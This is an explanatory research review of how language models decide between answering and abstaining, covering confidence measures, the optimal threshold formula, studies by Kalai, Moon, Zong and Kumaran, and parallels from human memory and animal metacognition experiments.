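# Do language models set their own threshold for answering, or follow the prompt?

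## The choice to answer or abstain, and the threshold that incentives imply

A language model abstains when it declines to answer a question that has a correct answer, for example by replying "I don't know". For many facts, a model has a candidate answer that is only probably right. Whether it gives that answer depends on its decision threshold, the confidence above which it answers and below which it abstains. Raising the threshold prevents some false answers but also withholds some correct ones.

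Suppose a user asks for the birthday of a little-known scientist, and the model's best guess has a 60% chance of being right. Under one scoring rule, a right answer earns 1 point, while a wrong answer and "I don't know" both earn 0. Answering then earns 0.6 points on average and abstaining earns 0, so the model should answer. Under a second rule, a wrong answer loses 3 points and the other scores stay the same. Answering now earns 0.6 × 1 − 0.4 × 3 = −0.6 points on average, so the model should abstain. If the model does switch, the cause could be a threshold that moved with the penalty, a drop in its confidence, or wording in the prompt that invited it to abstain. If it answers both times, it may have overestimated its chance of being right, or the penalty may have had no effect on it.

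*I-CALM* (Zong, Li and colleagues, 2026), a study of prompts that encourage models to hold back doubtful answers, distinguishes abstention from refusing a harmful request and from declining a question that has no answer. Zong and colleagues measure abstention by coverage, the share of questions that a model answers. A model that declines every question makes no errors but is useless, so they also check whether the model abstained on the right questions. They have it give its best guess after each abstention and count how many of those guesses are wrong.

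### How researchers measure confidence

Confidence is the model's estimate of how likely its answer is to be correct. Researchers cannot observe this estimate directly, so they measure proxies for it, and the choice of proxy can change the result.

Token-probability confidence is based on the probabilities a model gives, at each step of writing, to every possible next token (a word or piece of one). On a multiple-choice question, a researcher can read the probabilities of the option letters. Moon (2026), in *Abstention Is Not Threshold Compliance*, did this for four-option questions, rescaling the four probabilities to sum to one and averaging over four rotations of the options to even out any bias towards a particular letter. For free-text answers, Zong and colleagues took the geometric mean of the probabilities of the answer's tokens. Three tokens with probabilities 0.9, 0.8 and 0.5 give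 the cube root of their product, about 0.71. Using the plain product, 0.36, would penalize long answers for their length alone. Both methods measure confidence in one particular wording, so a model that splits its probability between two phrasings of the same fact can appear unsure of the fact. Some companies also don't release these probabilities, so Zong and colleagues could not compute the measure for GPT-5 mini or Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite.

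Researchers can measure verbal confidence without such access by asking the model for it. Moon let the model answer and then, in a second turn, asked for the probability, from 0 to 100, that the answer was correct. Zong and colleagues asked for the number together with the answer. The model may not act on the number it reports, however. Wang, Zhou and colleagues (2026) use it as their proxy for belief in *Are LLM Decisions Faithful to Verbal Confidence?*, but concede that a model's internal probability might fit its decisions better than the stated one.

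A third measure, P(True), asks the model to judge its own answer. Moon credits it to Kadavath and colleagues (2022). In a new chat, Moon showed the model the question and its earlier answer, labelled a "proposed answer", and asked whether that answer was correct, with "True" and "False" as lettered options. P(True) is the probability of the letter for "True" divided by the total probability of both letters. If "True" gets 0.6 and "False" gets 0.2, P(True) is 0.75. Moon ran each item with the options in both orders and averaged the two results.

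These figures may not be good probabilities. The test is calibration, which Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025) explain in *Why Language Models Hallucinate* using weather forecasts. A forecaster is calibrated if it rains on about 70% of the days with a 70% forecast, and likewise at every other level. Similarly, about 70% of the answers a calibrated model gives at 70% confidence are right. Models can be badly miscalibrated. On Humanity's Last Exam, a set of very hard academic questions, Wang and colleagues found that GPT-4.1-mini's verbal confidence averaged 91% under high penalties, with an expected calibration error of 0.84. This error is the average gap between confidence and accuracy across bands of confidence, so the model was wrong nearly all the time even though its stated confidence was high.

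Calibration is also not enough for deciding when to abstain. A model that gets 40% of questions right and reports 40% confidence on every question is perfectly calibrated, but its confidence doesn't help it choose which questions to skip. For that, its confidence must be higher on the questions it gets right than on those it gets wrong.

### The optimal rule

Let a right answer earn a points, a wrong answer lose b points, and an abstention earn g points. If p is the probability that the answer is right, answering earns on average

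p × a − (1 − p) × b.

Answering is the better choice when this exceeds g. Collecting the terms in p gives p × (a + b) > g + b, and so the rule is to answer when

p > (g + b) / (a + b).

The right-hand side is the implied threshold. It depends only on the payoffs; the difficulty of the question and the ability of the model affect p instead. In the simplest case, where a right answer earns 1, a wrong one loses L and abstaining earns nothing, the threshold is L/(1 + L), the form that Wang and colleagues use. The table gives the threshold for this case and others, including the payoffs of +1, −1 and +0.4 from Zong and colleagues' main experiments.

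| Right answer | Wrong answer | Abstention | Implied threshold |
|---|---|---|---|
| +1 | 0 | 0 | 0% |
| +1 | −1 | 0 | 50% |
| +1 | −3 | 0 | 75% |
| +1 | −9 | 0 | 90% |
| +1 | 0 | +0.75 | 75% |
| +1 | −1 | +0.4 | 70% |
| +1 | −100 | +0.4 | 99.4% |
| +100 | −1 | +0.4 | 1.4% |

As the penalty grows, the threshold rises quickly at first and then hardly at all. Raising the penalty from 0 to 1 lifts the threshold by 50 percentage points, while raising it from 9 to 99 lifts it by 9. Multiplying an already large penalty by ten may therefore require only a small change in behaviour, at least from a model whose confidence seldom falls between the two thresholds.

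By the same algebra, the average gain from answering rather than abstaining is (a + b) times the amount by which p exceeds the threshold. With a penalty of 9, the threshold is 90%, so answering at 60% confidence loses an average of 10 × 0.3 = 3 points, while answering at 89% loses only 0.1. A model can break the rule on many questions close to the threshold and lose very few points, so counting its violations can lead to a quite different assessment than counting the points it loses.

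Chow (1970), in *On Optimum Recognition Error and Reject Tradeoff*, worked out the rule for pattern recognition, where a machine may reject an input instead of classifying it, and described how the error rate falls as the rejection rate rises. *Optimal strategies for reject option classifiers*, a later paper on the same problem, credits Chow with the cost-based model, which assigns penalties to errors and rejections and minimises the expected total.

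Chow's rule is optimal only if p is correct. *Multiple Reject Thresholds for Improving Classification Reliability* (2000) shows that the rule stops being optimal when the estimated probabilities contain errors, and proposes a separate threshold for each class of input as a remedy. Language models have the same problem. Moon applied a 75% threshold to the raw P(True) of 12 checkpoints (saved versions of small open models), under a scheme that gives 0.75 points for abstaining and 1 for a right answer. The average score was 0.650 per question, worse than the 0.75 a model gets by abstaining on every question. With the same threshold, the score rose to about 0.76 when Moon first recalibrated P(True), using questions with known answers to map each value to the accuracy observed at that value.

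### Three wordings of one threshold

Payoffs matter only relative to one another. Adding the same amount to all three, or multiplying all three by the same positive number, leaves the threshold where it was. Start from 1 point for a right answer, 0.75 for abstaining and 0 for a wrong answer. Subtract 0.75 from each and multiply by 4, and the result is +1, 0 and −3. So a 75% credit for abstaining and a penalty of 3 points are the same incentive, and a prompt can convey it in at least three ways:

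- As payoffs: right answers earn 1 point, wrong answers lose 3, and "I don't know" earns 0. The model has to derive the 75% and then compare its confidence with it.
- As a credit: abstaining earns 75% of the mark for a right answer, and a wrong answer earns nothing. Here the threshold equals the credit, and little arithmetic remains.
- As a direct order: "Only answer if you are more than 75% sure", in one of Moon's versions. The model only has to make the comparison.

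To an ideal decision-maker all three are one instruction. A language model might handle them very differently, since it could fail at the arithmetic in the first and still manage the comparison in the third. Published prompts often mix the forms. The template that Kalai and colleagues proposed in 2025 gives the threshold as an order and then adds the penalty as the reason for it, so a model that complies may never have used the penalty. (For the 75% threshold they print a penalty of 2, which would imply 67%; their own formula gives 3, and Moon corrects the figure.)

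### Why the matter became practical

Until recently, few tests of language models gave them any reason to abstain. This is central to Kalai and colleagues' explanation of hallucinations, the plausible falsehoods that models state with confidence. *Evaluating large language models for accuracy incentivizes hallucinations* (Kalai, Nachum and colleagues, 2026) revises and extends the argument.

Kalai and colleagues trace hallucinations to pretraining, the stage in which a model learns to predict text. Some facts, such as birthdays, follow no pattern that a model could learn, so a model cannot reliably reproduce them if it has seen them at most once. If 20% of birthday facts appear exactly once in the training text, they expect the pretrained model to get at least about 20% of birthday facts wrong. Later training could teach the model to abstain on these facts. They argue that later training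 often fails to do so because developers compare models on benchmarks (standard sets of test questions) that give 1 point for a right answer and 0 for anything else.

That is the first row of the table, where the threshold is zero. Whatever the test-taker believes, some answer has a chance of being right, so guessing has a higher expected score than "I don't know", which earns nothing. Kalai and colleagues reviewed ten influential benchmarks and found that nine gave no credit for abstaining. The tenth, WildBench, grades replies on a scale of 1 to 10, and under its guidelines "I don't know" could score lower than a fair reply that contains invented facts.

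Two OpenAI models show what such grading does to a ranking. On SimpleQA, a benchmark of 4,326 short factual questions, Kalai and colleagues recorded these results when the prompt mentioned no scoring rule:

| Model | Right | Wrong | Abstained |
|---|---|---|---|
| o4-mini | 20.6% | 76.8% | 2.6% |
| GPT-5-mini | 16.0% | 20.8% | 63.2% |

o4-mini has higher accuracy than GPT-5-mini across all questions. It answered 97% of them and got about a fifth of those right, while GPT-5-mini answered 37% and got more than two fifths of those right. Any penalty above roughly 0.08 points per wrong answer would put GPT-5-mini ahead.

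The figures support the claim that accuracy scores favour guessing. They give weaker support to the claim that models keep guessing because of those scores, since GPT-5-mini abstained on most of the questions despite coming from an industry that relies heavily on these benchmarks. Kalai and colleagues document the incentive but do not measure how strongly it shaped any particular model.

One remedy is to penalise errors, as some national exams do or once did, including earlier versions of the American SAT. The penalty is hard to choose because a wrong guess about how many people an elevator can carry may do great harm, while one about an acronym does little. OpenAI's published guidelines for its models only rank the outcomes, from a right answer to no answer to a wrong one. Under the formula, that ranking is compatible with any threshold between 0 and 100%.

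Kalai and colleagues therefore propose stating the scoring rule in the question, and in the 2026 version they call the result an "open rubric". Developers then don't have to agree on one correct penalty, because a single model can be the best at every threshold as long as each prompt states which one applies. In the 2025 version, they call the ability this requires "behavioural calibration". A model with this ability answers when its chance of being right is above whatever threshold the prompt states, and abstains otherwise. An examiner can test for it by looking at right and wrong answers, without asking the model for a probability. Kalai and colleagues acknowledge that ordinary users rarely state a threshold, so good results under open rubrics may not carry over to everyday use.

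Stating a threshold also works only if models act on it. Instructions can change how often models abstain. When the SimpleQA prompt told GPT-5-mini never to abstain and to guess if unsure, its abstentions fell from 63.2% to 1.5% and its accuracy rose to 21.8%, slightly above o4-mini's 20.2% under the same instruction. But a model can follow that instruction without using its confidence, whereas applying a stated threshold of 75% requires comparing its confidence with the threshold. Four frontier models abstained more often as Kalai and colleagues raised the stated threshold, but a higher abstention rate can have causes other than that comparison.

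Under Moon's stricter definition, a model complies with a stated threshold if it answers exactly when its own probability of being right exceeds that threshold. That probability is not observable, but if it stays the same whichever threshold the prompt states, compliance has two testable consequences. Coverage must never rise as the threshold rises, and a model that declines a question at 50% must also decline it at 90%. A model can pass both checks without complying, for instance by abstaining on everything.

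## What would tell a model's own rule from obedience to a prompt

A model that abstains more often when the penalty for errors is higher is doing what the optimal rule requires, but it may not be using the penalty to decide. The prompt that states the penalty also mentions abstaining, and it may supply a threshold. To find out which of these mattered, a researcher has to vary them one at a time and predict beforehand what effect each would have.

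### Five explanations and their predictions

The simplest explanation is that training has left the model with a fixed tendency to abstain, which incentives don't change. This tendency can include a threshold. A model that declines whenever its confidence is below 60% has a rule of its own, even if it uses the same threshold whatever the penalty for an error.

Another possibility is that mentioning "I don't know" in a prompt makes that reply more likely, whatever number comes with it. Zong and colleagues found that the mention can have a very large effect even when the prompt contains no penalty or threshold. On PopQA, a benchmark weighted towards obscure facts, GPT-5 mini answered 97% of the questions when simply asked for an answer, but 29% when asked to reply "I don't know" if uncertain. A small Llama model given the second instruction answered 0.2%.

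A model may also compare its own confidence with a threshold that the prompt writer chose and stated. Or it may derive the threshold from stated payoffs, either by calculating the percentage or by comparing the average score for answering with the score for abstaining.

The last explanation is that the model adjusts to incentives that nobody has stated as a rule. It could pick them up from feedback on earlier answers, from other facts in the context, or from rewards during training. *Evidence for Limited Metacognition in LLMs* (Ackerman, 2025) describes a game in which the model could answer each question itself or pass it to a teammate, and the aim was to get as many right as possible between them. The prompt gave no threshold, only a record of earlier questions that showed how often the teammate was right. Delegating is not quite abstaining, but it implies a similar threshold, because the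 team does best if the model answers only when its own chance of being right exceeds the teammate's accuracy. Nearly all the models delegated more to a better teammate. Some were very reluctant to delegate even to one with a perfect record, which suggests that they also have a fixed habit of answering themselves.

Suppose a model is 70% confident in its answer to a question. A right answer earns 1 point, abstaining earns 0, and the penalty for a wrong answer is 1, 3 or 9 points. The implied thresholds are 50%, 75% and 90%, so the model's best choice is to answer at the lowest penalty and decline at the other two. The table shows what the model would do under each explanation alone.

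| Explanation | Effect of a bare mention of "I don't know" | Payoffs stated (−1, −3, −9) | Thresholds stated (50%, 75%, 90%) | Penalties met only in feedback |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed habit | None | Same choice each time | Same choice each time | Same choice each time |
| Reaction to the mention of abstaining | More abstention | Same choice each time, usually decline | Same choice each time, usually decline | Same choice each time |
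| Application of a stated threshold | None | Same choice each time | Answer, decline, decline | Same choice each time |
| Derivation from stated payoffs | None | Answer, decline, decline | Answer, decline, decline | Same choice each time |
| Adjustment to unstated incentives | None | Same choice each time | Same choice each time | Answer, decline, decline |

Derivation has two entries of "answer, decline, decline" because a model that can work out a threshold and compare its confidence with it should also be able to make the comparison when it is given the threshold.

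The example also shows that a test can easily miss the difference. At 70% confidence, the best choice changes only between penalties of 1 and 3. An experimenter who tried only 3 and 9 would see the model decline both times, as it also would if it were just reacting to the mention of abstaining. Questions at 40% or 95% confidence would not help either, because the best choice is the same at all three penalties. A test therefore needs questions on which the model's confidence falls between the thresholds being compared.

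Training complicates the table further. Suppose developers train a model with a constant penalty of 3 and it ends up with a threshold near 75%. If later prompts don't move that threshold, the model will behave as if it had a fixed habit, even though it acquired the habit by adjusting to an incentive. Tests of the finished model can show whether prompts move its threshold, but not where the threshold came from.

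### How an instruction and the model's confidence work together

Both explanations can be true. If a prompt says "answer only if you are more than 75% sure", the instruction sets the threshold but doesn't specify which questions fall below it. Two models could obey it perfectly and still decline different questions, because one knows more chemistry and the other more football. *Causal Evidence that Language Models use Confidence to Drive Behavior* (Kumaran, Daw and colleagues, 2026) separates these two contributions into stages, in which the model first forms its confidence and then compares it with a threshold.

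Even the crude instruction to say "I don't know" left the model much of the decision about when to abstain. Zong and colleagues collected GPT-5 mini's best guess after each abstention. Judging by those guesses, the model had declined 88% of the questions it would have got wrong and 53% of those it would have got right. The instruction was the same for every question, so something in the model's processing of each question must have produced the difference. This doesn't establish that the model relied on confidence, because a model could also decline questions about names that look obscure.

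A prompt may fully determine the level of a model's threshold but have little influence on which questions the model answers, so we have to ask separately about each whether the model is following its own rule or the prompt.

### Payoffs in a prompt are also text

One objection is that a model that derives its threshold from payoffs is still only obeying the prompt, because "wrong answers lose 3 points" is a roundabout way of telling it to be careful. The model gets the penalty from the words of the prompt, just as it gets any instruction. Zong and colleagues stated their payoffs in ordinary language and never used them to update the model, so it lost nothing when it was wrong.

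Giving someone the facts behind a rule is different from ordering them to follow it. A shopper told to "buy the larger pack" needs no arithmetic. A shopper given two prices and two weights may buy the same pack, but has to work out which is cheaper by weight, and would have bought the other one if the prices had been different. Similarly, a model can follow the instruction "answer only above 75%" without understanding any payoff, but it can get from payoffs of +1, −3 and 0 to 75% only through some equivalent of the calculation.

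An experimenter can test this difference by choosing payoffs whose threshold is unlikely to appear in any training text. For example, +7 for a right answer, −4 for a wrong one and +2 for abstaining imply a threshold of 6/11, or about 55%. Another test is to give an instruction that conflicts with the payoffs, as the misprinted template by Kalai and colleagues does by accident. If the instruction sets the threshold at 75% and the payoffs imply 67%, a model with 70% confidence should decline if it follows the instruction and answer if it follows the payoffs.

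Part of the objection still holds, because payoffs imply a threshold only if the goal is to score points, and the prompt supplies that goal too. A model that passes these tests has worked out its own threshold, but for a goal it was given. The same is true of a student taking an exam that penalises wrong answers, and few people would call the student's decision to leave a question blank mere obedience.

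### Fitting a rule and following it

A 75% threshold could correctly predict a model's choices on a thousand questions even if the model doesn't use that threshold. The philosopher Quine (1970), in *Methodological Reflections on Current Linguistic Theory*, explained why by distinguishing rules that fit behavior, meaning they describe it correctly, from rules that guide it, meaning they help cause it. He imagined two Danish schools that teach boys English from different grammar books. The two sets of rules allow exactly the same sentences, so both fit every boy's speech, but each guides only the boys who learned it. Both also fit the speech of native English speakers without guiding them.

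Quine held that a rule guides speakers only if they know it and can state it. The linguist Noam Chomsky and his followers held that native speakers follow rules they can't state. Quine didn't rule this out, but asked what evidence could favour one set of unstated rules over another with the same output. That evidence would have to come from something other than the output, such as which transformations or inferences speakers accept. In *Quine and Chomsky*, King reports a general consensus that Chomsky answered Quine's arguments, but disagrees with it.

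A rule can fit a model's choices to answer or abstain without being the rule the model follows, so fit alone is not enough evidence. For example, "decline questions about minor scientists and exact dates" might fit the same thousand choices as the 75% threshold, if those are the topics on which the model is unsure. If the penalty for a wrong answer falls to 1, the threshold rule predicts that the model will answer questions on which it is 60% or 70% confident, while the topic rule predicts no change.

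Quine's condition is less useful here. A language model can recite the formula L/(1 + L) from its training without using it when it answers. It might also act on an internal quantity that it can't put into words. Asking the model which rule it followed raises another difficulty that Quine noted. If researchers have no independent test of what the "real" rule is, they are asking a question that they don't understand themselves. They can learn more by intervening on a supposed cause and seeing whether the model's choices change.

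### What a choice leaves open

When a model abstains, we learn that its confidence was below its threshold, but not what either value was. Suppose one model's confidence is spread evenly between 0 and 100% across a set of questions, and its threshold is 90%. Another model's confidence is spread evenly between 0 and 50%, and its threshold is 45%. Both decline 90% of the questions, the first because it is cautious and the second because it is rarely confident.

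This is the identification problem, and it also affects comparisons of a model with itself. Suppose the model with evenly spread confidence starts with a threshold of 45%, so it abstains on 45% of questions. A warning of a heavy penalty is then added to the prompt, and abstentions rise to 90%. The threshold may have doubled, or the warning may have halved the model's confidence in every answer and left the threshold unchanged. Either change would produce the same choice on every question.

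An absence of change is ambiguous as well. In *Monitoring and Control Processes in the Strategic Regulation of Memory Accuracy*, Koriat and Goldsmith (1996) simulated a person with only two levels of confidence, 0 and 100%. Moving the threshold anywhere between them did not change what the person answered. A model whose confidence clusters at the extremes could likewise seem to follow a fixed rule even if its threshold moved a long way.

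Signal detection theory, which psychologists use to study decisions based on uncertain evidence, separates two properties that a raw abstention rate combines. Sensitivity is how well the evidence distinguishes two cases, and the criterion is how strong the evidence must be before the decision-maker responds. In a typical memory experiment, the two cases are studied words and new words, and a person responds "old" when a word seems familiar enough. For abstention, the two cases are right and wrong candidate answers, and the response is to give the answer.

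Let H be the share of right candidates that a model gives and F the share of wrong candidates that it gives. The usual measure of sensitivity is

d′ = z(H) − z(F),

where z converts a share into a position on a bell curve, in standard deviations from the middle. The corresponding measure of the criterion is −½ × (z(H) + z(F)), and higher values mean more caution. Suppose a model gives 84% of its right candidates and 50% of its wrong ones. Then d′ is about 1 and the criterion about −0.5. After a rise in the penalty, it gives 50% of the right candidates and 16% of the wrong ones. The value of d′ is still about 1, but the criterion is now +0.5. The model has become more cautious and is just as good as before at telling its right answers from its wrong ones. If it had given 50% of both, d′ would have dropped to zero, and its abstentions would have had nothing to do with correctness.

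These measures cannot distinguish a higher threshold from a uniform drop in confidence. If every candidate lost the same amount of confidence on this scale, H and F would fall exactly as they do when the threshold rises, and the measured criterion would increase in both cases. Separating the two requires measuring confidence independently or controlling it.

Koriat and Goldsmith add that the standard signal detection method for "old" and "new" judgements can't be applied unchanged to people who are free to withhold answers. In that case, how much a person remembers is separate from how well they can tell good memories from bad ones. A witness who remembers very little can still give perfectly accurate testimony if they know which details to trust and report only those. Researchers can adapt the theory by applying it to people's judgements of their own answers, an approach called type-2 signal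 detection. *No Special K!* (2007) did this with questions from the SAT, the American college admission test, and varied the penalty for wrong answers to see how people set their threshold for answering.

### People who could withhold an answer

Koriat and Goldsmith's two experiments on University of Haifa students come close to what a test of language models would need. In the first, 71 students took a test of 60 general-knowledge questions, either writing in their own answers or choosing from five options. They had to answer every question and rate the probability that each answer was right. They then took the same test again with money at stake and permission to skip questions. A right answer earned 1 shekel and a skipped question earned nothing. A wrong answer cost some students 1 shekel and others 10, implying thresholds of 50% and 91%.

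Students who faced the larger penalty answered 26.9 questions on average, against 30.9 for the others. To estimate each student's threshold, Koriat and Goldsmith tested every confidence level the student had used and kept the one that matched the most of that student's decisions to answer or skip. These thresholds accounted for 92% of all decisions. They averaged 61% under the small penalty and 84% under the large one. The larger penalty raised the threshold, but by less than the payoffs implied.

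| Penalty | Implied threshold | Estimated, written answers | Estimated, five options |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 shekel | 50% | 50% | 71% |
| 10 shekels | 91% | 80% | 88% |

The difference between test types suggests that a threshold isn't purely a response to payoffs. With the same penalty of 1 shekel, the average threshold was 50% for students who wrote their own answers and 71% for students who chose from a list. These estimates are rough, because any threshold between two neighbouring ratings would sort a student's choices equally well, and each estimate is the top of that range.

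Two details of the payment could have affected the result. The small penalty applied to a random sample of 15 questions and the large one to every answer given, so the groups differed in more than the size of the penalty. Koriat and Goldsmith also promised the students they would never owe money, so anyone who expected to finish below zero had little reason to fear another error. This may help explain why the average stayed under 91%.

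The students rated their confidence before the penalties were introduced, so the penalties can't have distorted the ratings. This largely solves the identification problem, but a large penalty might still have lowered the students' confidence during the second test, when nobody was measuring it.

Koriat and Goldsmith's second experiment deliberately lowered sensitivity, which is how closely confidence follows correctness. They gave 30 students a mixture of ordinary questions and deceptive ones, such as the capital of Australia, which many people confidently say is Sydney. Gamma, a rank correlation with a maximum of 1, was 0.90 between confidence and correctness for the ordinary questions and 0.26 for the deceptive ones. The students still relied on their confidence, as gamma between confidence and the decision to answer was 0.95 for ordinary questions and 0.88 for deceptive ones. The estimated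 thresholds, 68% and 63%, did not differ significantly. People can therefore apply a consistent threshold even when their confidence is a poor guide to correctness. A language model that abstains on the wrong questions could likewise have a sound decision rule but unreliable confidence.

The order of the two tests also mattered. Students who first answered everything and rated their confidence had an average threshold of 75%, against 56% for those who began with the test that allowed skipping. Most of the difference came from the deceptive questions. Asking for confidence may therefore change the threshold the researcher wants to measure, and asking a model for a probability before it answers carries the same risk.

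### Animals that could decline a trial

Animals can't read a stated threshold or stated payoffs, so if an animal declines difficult trials, the reason must be habit or learning from experience. The long dispute over these experiments has been about what the animals learned.

*The Cognitive Architecture of Uncertainty* (Smith, Jackson and Church, 2019) describes the 1995 experiment, conducted by Smith and others, that began this line of research. A bottlenose dolphin named Natua heard a tone and had to touch one response if it was 2,100 Hz and another if it was lower, between 1,200 and 2,099 Hz. A third response let him decline the trial and move on to an easy one. He could distinguish tones as little as about 20 Hz apart, and he declined most often near 2,085 Hz, where he was most likely to err. On some trials he also swam slowly, waggled his head or worked his jaw. Observers who didn't know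 the pitch rated how hesitant he seemed, and their ratings rose and fell with pitch in the same pattern as his use of the third response.

Critics replied that simple reinforcement could explain the result. Tones near 2,085 Hz had led to many errors and few rewards, so the dolphin could simply have learned to avoid them. Some critics built mathematical models in which past rewards determine how strongly each tone encourages or discourages each response, and these models reproduced the animals' choices without any monitoring of uncertainty.

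Smith and colleagues object that such a model would fit an obviously self-aware person equally well. This is Quine's point about fitting, and it applies to both explanations. If monitoring and reinforcement predict the same curve, the curve is not evidence for either. Progress came from experiments in which their predictions differed.

- Robert Hampton tested the memory of macaques, which saw an image and, after a delay, had to pick it out from several. They could decline the test for a less attractive food. On some trials Hampton showed no image at all, and the monkeys declined far more often, although the delay was the same. When they chose to take the test after a long delay, they did well. The length of the delay can't explain either result.
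- Smith, Redford and colleagues, in *Dissociating uncertainty responses and reinforcement signals in the comparative study*, addressed the objection by withholding feedback until the end of a block of trials. A monkey that was right twice, wrong once and declined once might receive two rewards in a row and then a time-out, with no way to match them to particular trials.
- Couchman, Coutinho and colleagues, in *Beyond stimulus cues and reinforcement signals*, combined delayed and reordered feedback with a series of quite different tasks, so that an aversion learned in one would be of little use in the next. Both monkeys and humans still declined the hardest trials.

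An animal might also decline a test because no other response attracts it strongly, without assessing its chances. *Are there Metacognitivists in the Fox Hole?*, a study of an arctic fox, describes how Kornell, Son and Terrace addressed this by having monkeys answer first and bet afterwards. A high bet brought a large reward if the answer was right and nothing if it was wrong, while a low bet always brought a small reward. The monkeys bet high more often after right answers than after errors. They had already answered by then, so they could not have been declining the test for lack of a more attractive response.

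*Metacognition in nonhuman primates* (Subias, Katsu and Yamada, 2024) reports a consensus that great apes and some macaques monitor some of their own mental processes, but the evidence on capuchin monkeys is unclear. It also notes that people may rely on external cues to judge their own knowledge, so a response to such cues doesn't rule out monitoring. Behaving differently when uncertain is not the same as knowing that one is uncertain. Only the behaviour matters for the decision threshold, because a model's confidence can control its choices whether or not the model is aware of it.

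The reinforcement objection applies directly to trained language models. A model that loses points for inventing birthdays may learn to decline questions about birthdays, including those it could have answered. Hampton (2019) distinguishes "public" signals, which an outside observer can also detect, from "private" ones, which only the animal can detect. For a model, the topic and length of a question are public. Ackerman tried to remove the influence of such signals by controlling for topic, question length, the share of non-letter characters and, where available, human difficulty ratings. For some models, Ackerman also controlled for the model's own estimate of how many college-educated people would know the answer. If confidence still predicts delegation after these controls, the model is probably using more than a general impression that the question is hard.

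### Ways to separate the explanations

The most basic remedy is to change only the incentive. Language models are better subjects for this than people, because a researcher can ask a model the same question under every penalty, each time in a fresh chat with no memory of the earlier rounds. If the choices change, neither a fixed habit nor a reaction to the mention of abstaining, which was present every time, can be the whole explanation. But the model might still be treating a bigger number as a sterner warning.

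Equivalent payoffs can test whether a model derives its threshold. Scoring +10 for a right answer, −30 for a wrong one and 0 for abstaining implies the same 75% threshold as +1, −3 and 0. A model that derives its threshold should make the same choices under both, while one that reacts to the size of the penalty will abstain more under the first. A prompt that states the threshold directly tests whether the model can apply it. If the model succeeds when told to answer only above 75% confidence but fails when given the payoffs, it can apply a threshold but has trouble deriving one from payoffs.

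A researcher can also apply Moon's check for reversals, where a model declines a question at a low threshold but answers it at a higher one. Coverage figures alone can hide these. For example, coverage might fall from 60 questions in 100 to 40, as it should, even though the model declined 10 of those 40 at the lower threshold. Some reversals may be noise, because a model can reply differently to the same prompt, so the researcher needs to repeat each condition and count the reversals that occur when the prompt hasn't changed.

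Comparing error rates at equal coverage shows whether a prompt improved the selection of questions or only reduced their number. With payoffs and general principles of honesty in the prompt, GPT-5 mini answered 56.4% of the PopQA questions, and 35.5% of those answers were wrong. When Zong and colleagues instead kept the same share of questions by taking those with the highest verbal confidence, the error rate was 32.3%. It was 53.3% when the model answered nearly everything. The model's own choices were almost as good as a strict cut-off on its stated confidence. Similar error rates don't prove that both methods kept the same questions, so the lists need comparing too. If two prompts lead to equal coverage and the model declines nearly the same questions under both, the prompts probably move a threshold along the same confidence ranking, but if the lists differ, the wording has affected more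 than the threshold.

None of these comparisons holds the model's confidence constant. A researcher can do that by supplying the probability, for instance by telling the model that a proposed answer has a 70% chance of being right and asking whether to submit it. If the model accepts that figure, its opinion of its own knowledge has no role, so a switch from submitting at a penalty of 1 to withholding at a penalty of 3 must come from the decision rule. A model that makes this switch but fails to adjust on ordinary questions can handle the payoffs, so the fault is probably in its confidence or in how it uses that confidence.

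## How models choose when no threshold is stated

Kumaran and colleagues gave five language models the same 1,000 questions and let them decline to answer, without stating a threshold or payoffs. Four of the models declined between 27% and 82% of the questions. The fifth, Llama 3.1 70B, declined only 4%, and the researchers left it out of their analysis. All five received the same prompt, so the prompt alone can't explain why some models declined more often than others.

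### Confidence measured before abstaining was possible

Kumaran and colleagues turned the SimpleQA questions into a multiple-choice test. A small Google model, Gemma 3 12B, wrote three wrong options for each question: one close to the right answer, one less close and one unrelated. For a question about who won an engineering award in 2010, the options were Michael Sugeno (the right answer), Kazuo Tanaka, Linus Pauling and "Golden Gate".

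In the first phase, each model had to choose one of the four options, and the researchers recorded the probability it gave to its choice. In a separate prompt, they showed the model its answer and asked it to rate its confidence in words, on a ten-step scale from "No chance" to "Almost certain". In the second phase, the models saw the same questions with a fifth option for declining. Like Koriat and Goldsmith, the researchers measured confidence first, so that the later choice to answer or decline couldn't distort it.

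The raw probabilities were much too high, so Kumaran and colleagues corrected them by temperature scaling. This method divides the model's raw score for each option by a constant before converting the scores into probabilities. A constant above 1 pulls the probabilities closer together. The researchers chose each model's constant to bring confidence as close as possible to accuracy on a separate set of 1,000 questions. The constant was 4.1 for GPT-4o, which turns odds of 60 to 1 between two options into about 2.7 to 1, and 29.3 for DeepSeek's 671-billion-parameter model.

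### The fitted thresholds

To find the threshold behind each model's choices, the researchers fitted a logistic model, which predicts the probability of a yes-or-no outcome:

probability of abstaining = σ(β₀ + β₁ × C + β₂ × D).

Here C is the model's confidence from the first phase and D is how easy the question is, measured as the share of 20 GPT-4o runs that got it right. The function σ(x) = 1/(1 + e^−x) turns any number into a probability. It equals 50% when x is zero, so the fitted threshold is the confidence at which the sum in brackets is zero:

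C = −(β₀ + β₂ × D) / β₁.

For Gemma 3 27B, the three coefficients were 2.69, −5.57 and −0.84. On a question of average difficulty (D = 0.66), the formula gives a confidence threshold of (2.69 − 0.84 × 0.66) / 5.57, or about 38%, above which Gemma was more likely to answer than abstain.

| Model | Accuracy when it had to answer | Abstained | Accuracy of the answers it gave | Fitted threshold |
|---|---|---|---|---|
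| GPT-4o | 63.7% | 56.6% | 69.1% | 77% |
| DeepSeek 671B | 67.7% | 82.0% | 76.7% | 74% |
| Qwen 80B | 65.8% | 43.8% | 71.4% | 67.5% |
| Gemma 3 27B | 55.1% | 27.2% | 57.1% | 38% |

The fourth column is calculated from the shares of right and wrong answers. Kumaran and colleagues report slightly higher accuracies for Qwen (73.1%) and Gemma (60.5%), which don't match those shares.

The 77% threshold for GPT-4o is uncertain. It matches the coefficients of the researchers' largest statistical model, which uses confidence, difficulty and two other kinds of predictor. Their version that uses confidence alone has coefficients of 2.746 and −4.871, which put the threshold at 2.746/4.871, or 56%. Adding weak predictors should barely change the threshold for an average question, so one of the two figures probably doesn't describe an average question. At 77%, GPT-4o would need more confidence to answer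 than any of the other three models, but at 56% it would need little better than even odds.

These percentages are also on the researchers' scale, which depends on the constant of 4.1 that GPT-4o has no access to. A threshold of 77% on that scale would be above 99% on the model's raw probabilities. The model may well have a boundary between answering and abstaining, but there is no reason to think it represents that boundary as "77%".

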